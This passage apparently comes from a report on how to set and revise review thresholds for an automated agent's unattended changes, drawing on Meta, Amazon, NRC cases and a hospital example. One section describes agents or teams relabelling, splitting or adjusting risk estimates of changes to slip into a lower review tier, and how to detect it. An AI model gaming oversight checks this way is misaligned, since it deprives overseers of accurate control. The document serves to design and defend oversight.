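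A footnote offers better support. Experts examined every serious incident and seem to have judged, though the wording is unclear, that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, skipping review did no harm. But the company's own experts made these judgements in hindsight, so they need checking, and Meta probably has the data to do it. People used to review changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, so Meta could compare the incident rate in that band before and after the threshold changed.

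### A trial that would answer the question

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta would take changes in the new band that pass every other check, release a random half unattended, and send the other half to reviewers. Meta would count every change in its assigned group, even if a reviewer rejected it. The unattended group's incident rate estimates p, and the reviewed group's estimates p(1 − r). The difference, pr, is the chance that a review prevents an incident, which is the quantity used in the threshold formula.

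Suppose the incident rates were 0.08% without review and 0.04% with it. Each review would then have a 0.04% chance of preventing an incident. If a review costs $40, dropping it makes sense only if an incident costs less than $100,000.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 59,000 changes in each group. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. If 4,000 a day fell in the new band, the trial would take about a month. It would need to be larger if changes from the same runbook tend to fail together. Meta should decide beforehand how many incidents would end the trial early.

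The hospital has too few patches for such a trial, but it can learn from those it already holds back for review. With the threshold at 0.126%, reviewers see about 370 riskier patches a month, or 4,440 a year. The hospital's estimates predict about seven bad patches among these, including those the reviewers stop. If the hospital finds 20, its estimates for these patches are too low and the threshold should not rise. This check takes no extra work, and it covers the patches that a looser threshold would let through.

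### Amazon's 90 days of stricter review

In March 2026, after outages on its retail website, Amazon reportedly tightened its rules for 90 days on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. According to NDTV's account of a Business Insider report on internal documents, two people had to review an engineer's work before each change. Engineers also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool and an automated system that enforced Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction". According to the documents, an outage on 2 March caused 120,000 lost orders and another on 5 March caused 6.3 million.

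The accounts differ on AI's role. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that in the one involving an AI tool, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV reported that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger the 2 March outage, which may be the same incident. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's reporting that Treadwell also described safeguards for generative AI as not yet fully established.

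Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports stricter rules for every change to certain systems, whether or not AI was involved. It also reports Amazon's statement that senior engineers need not approve every AI-assisted change. These accounts can both be true, because the stricter rules cover only certain systems. If they are, Amazon tightened its rules according to what a change could damage, which is more sensible than singling out AI because an engineer who follows an outdated wiki without any AI can cause the same outage.

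But if the internal documents are right, a second reviewer would not have prevented the larger outage, because someone made that change without using the formal approval process. Preventing this requires a gate that blocks any change without an approval. After an incident, an organisation should find out whether the limit was too loose or the change bypassed it, since tightening the limit helps only in the first case.

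The 90 days would have ended around mid-June, but Amazon does not seem to have said publicly whether it then lifted the rules or whether outages had fallen. According to The Next Web, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June that companies should not rely on people to approve AI agents' actions, because people soon stop paying attention. His argument may be consistent with the March policy, since Treadwell had described the extra review as temporary and promised more durable automated safeguards.

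Even if outages fell, that would not prove that the extra review worked. Suppose a website averages one severe incident a week. By chance alone, it will have four or more in a single week about once a year, and the following week will probably be better whatever anyone does. Extra review also slows work down. If engineers make half as many changes, incidents may halve without any change becoming safer. A fair test would compare incidents per change with the average for the previous year, and with similar systems that kept the old rules.

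### The NRC's new screening thresholds

The NRC revised one of its inspection thresholds in 2026. If a nuclear plant's operator fails to meet a requirement or standard, and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, the NRC calls this a performance deficiency. Inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is "minor" or "more than minor". Only those that are more than minor become inspection findings, which the NRC grades green, white, yellow or red, from least to most significant.

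The NRC's new criteria for screening performance deficiencies took effect on 18 May (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). For example, a deficiency is now minor if the affected safety system could still do its job without repairs or a new analysis. If the system needed either, the deficiency is a green finding, which means it has very low significance. The new criteria leave less to an inspector's judgement than the old ones. The NRC expects them to produce fewer green findings, although operators must still correct every violation.

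The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argues for reducing inspection. Over 25 years, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment faults that could have contributed to an accident) had fallen by about 60%. Emergency shutdowns had roughly halved, and findings more serious than green had fallen by about 70%, but inspection hours had fallen by only 7%. Together with changes already approved, the staff's proposals would cut direct inspection by 38%.

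The staff gave less weight to the number of green findings, partly because it depended on how inspectors interpreted the threshold. Green findings will probably fall after May 2026 because the criteria have changed, which will not show that plants have become safer. The hospital should be equally careful with any count that depends on its own definitions.

The plants achieved this record under the fuller inspection programme, which weakens the staff's case because the record does not show how they will perform with less inspection. The staff acknowledge that the trends cannot show exactly how many hours are needed. Similarly, an agent's record under review does not show how it will perform with less review.

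The staff could propose the changes, but only the Commission that heads the agency could approve them. A staff member formally objected to the new screening criteria, and the NRC recorded the objection and its answer in a nonpublic document. One commissioner wrote in a published vote that the new criteria should not weaken oversight "provided that licensees are effective in resolving non-compliances". That condition needs monitoring, and the Commission kept the team inspection that examines how licensees find and fix their own problems, but it will now happen every three years instead of every two, with two fewer inspectors.

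The NRC's plan for checking the results of its inspection changes is weaker than its plan for making them. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission suspended a scheduled review of the existing engineering inspections and ordered a review 24 months after the new inspections begin. But each plant will have the new engineering inspection only once every three years, so if the NRC spreads them evenly, about a third of plants will not have had one by then. The Commission also says the NRC could readjust its inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", but not how large a decline that would be. Setting a figure before the change would have been better, because nobody yet had a result to defend.

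The loosening has since continued. NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, downgraded a "substantial potential for overexposure", a near miss in which a worker could easily have received too much radiation. This had been grounds for a finding more serious than green, but is now only a sign that a deficiency is more than minor.

### Who may change a threshold

A threshold should be easier to tighten than to loosen, like the level of scrutiny in Pan and Hou's gate. RADAR's operators, for example, can pause automation for a type of change that causes an incident. The hospital could let any engineer on duty do the same without having to prove that the agent was at fault.

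Some failures are expected under any threshold above zero, so not every failure justifies tightening it. If the hospital lowered tier B's threshold after each one, nearly every patch would eventually need review, and reviewers would be more tired and catch less. A failure that nobody had considered possible matters more, because the estimates did not allow for it.

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
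|---|---|---|
| A familiar kind of failure, within the budget | Record it and repair the damage | Engineer on duty |
| A new kind of failure, or an out-of-scope change that got through | Pause unattended changes of that class | Any engineer on duty |
| Four tier B failures in three months, or five in a year | Halve the threshold or review every patch until the cause is clear | IT director |
| A higher loss per failure | Lower the threshold at once | IT director |
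| Good results from the patches that a higher threshold would admit | Raise the threshold by one small step | Whoever set the tier's tolerance |

The IT director should not be able to raise tier B's threshold alone. At 0.15%, about 750 patches a month would run unattended, and their expected losses would be $11,250. That exceeds the $8,000 the board allowed, so the board has to decide.

A tighter rule also needs an end date and a test of whether it worked. Otherwise each incident adds a rule that nobody has the authority or evidence to remove. The 90-day limit was a good feature of Amazon's reported policy.

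### How revision goes wrong

People often mistake near misses for proof of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had come to accept damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely.

Suppose ten of the hospital's firewall rules have exposed the booking server, and each time a password stopped anyone from getting in. If a password fails 10% of the time, ten such mistakes cause one breach on average, but there is a 35% chance that they cause none. A rising number of near misses with no failures is the warning sign, especially if incident reports give "no harm resulted" as the reason for closing the case. When the hospital judges whether to trust the agent with a class of changes, it should count each near miss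 as a failure.

People and agents may also split or relabel changes to fit a lower tier. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that wants to finish its work will learn which descriptions pass. Targets make it more likely. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) warns Amazon's engineers that counts of code changes and reviews can do harm when used as targets, although he finds that these measures currently correlate well with results. If the hospital rewarded its IT department for the share of changes that run unattended, more changes would probably be labelled tier A.

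An unusual number of changes just inside a limit is a warning sign. If patches' risks are spread evenly up to 0.2%, about 30 of the 1,000 each month should have estimates between 0.120% and 0.126%. If 90 do, and few are just above 0.126%, somebody or something is probably adjusting the estimates to pass. Several small requests from one ticket within an hour are another sign. The hospital can have someone outside the agent's team assign tiers to a random sample of changes without seeing the original labels, then compare the two sets of tiers.

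Emergency exceptions can become permanent because removing one takes effort and might break something, while keeping it causes no immediate trouble. Suppose the firewall team lets the agent skip approval for a weekend while it blocks an attack. The attack is over by Monday, but the permission remains, and by summer the agent is using it for ordinary rules. The warning signs are exceptions with no end date, repeated renewals, and a growing share of changes made through the emergency route. If two of the hospital's 90 firewall changes in January used that route and 12 of its changes in June did, either emergencies have increased or the normal route is too slow. Each exception should expire automatically within a few days, and a second renewal should need approval from the people responsible for the tier. If they keep renewing it, they should either change the rule openly, with evidence, or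 fix the delay that people are avoiding.

### A review schedule for the hospital

Most of these checks use records that the gate already keeps. They should be frequent where evidence accumulates quickly and less frequent where results from a short period would mostly reflect chance.

| When | What to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Any injury, near miss in tier C or D, or new kind of failure | Engineer on duty, with the patient safety committee for tier D |
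| Weekly | Near misses in tiers A and B; use of the emergency route; exceptions about to expire | Head of IT operations |
| Monthly | Actual losses against estimated ones; changes just inside a limit; the share of changes in each tier | IT director |
| Quarterly | Stated against observed failure rates; planted faulty requests; tiers of 50 randomly chosen changes | Someone outside the agent's team |
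| Yearly | Losses per failure, cost of review, risk tolerances, and rules added after incidents | The board, with the patient safety committee for tier D |
| When the agent's model or instructions change | Which parts of its record still apply | IT director |

When the board revises a threshold, it should state in advance what result would reverse the change. Suppose it raises tier B's monthly budget to $11,250 and its threshold to 0.15% for six months. In that time, about 720 patches that would previously have gone to reviewers will run unattended. If the estimates are right, about one of these patches will fail, and the chance of four or more failures is only about 2%. A fourth failure therefore returns the threshold to 0.126% immediately. Otherwise, it returns to 0.126% after six months unless the board reviews the results and votes to keep the higher threshold.
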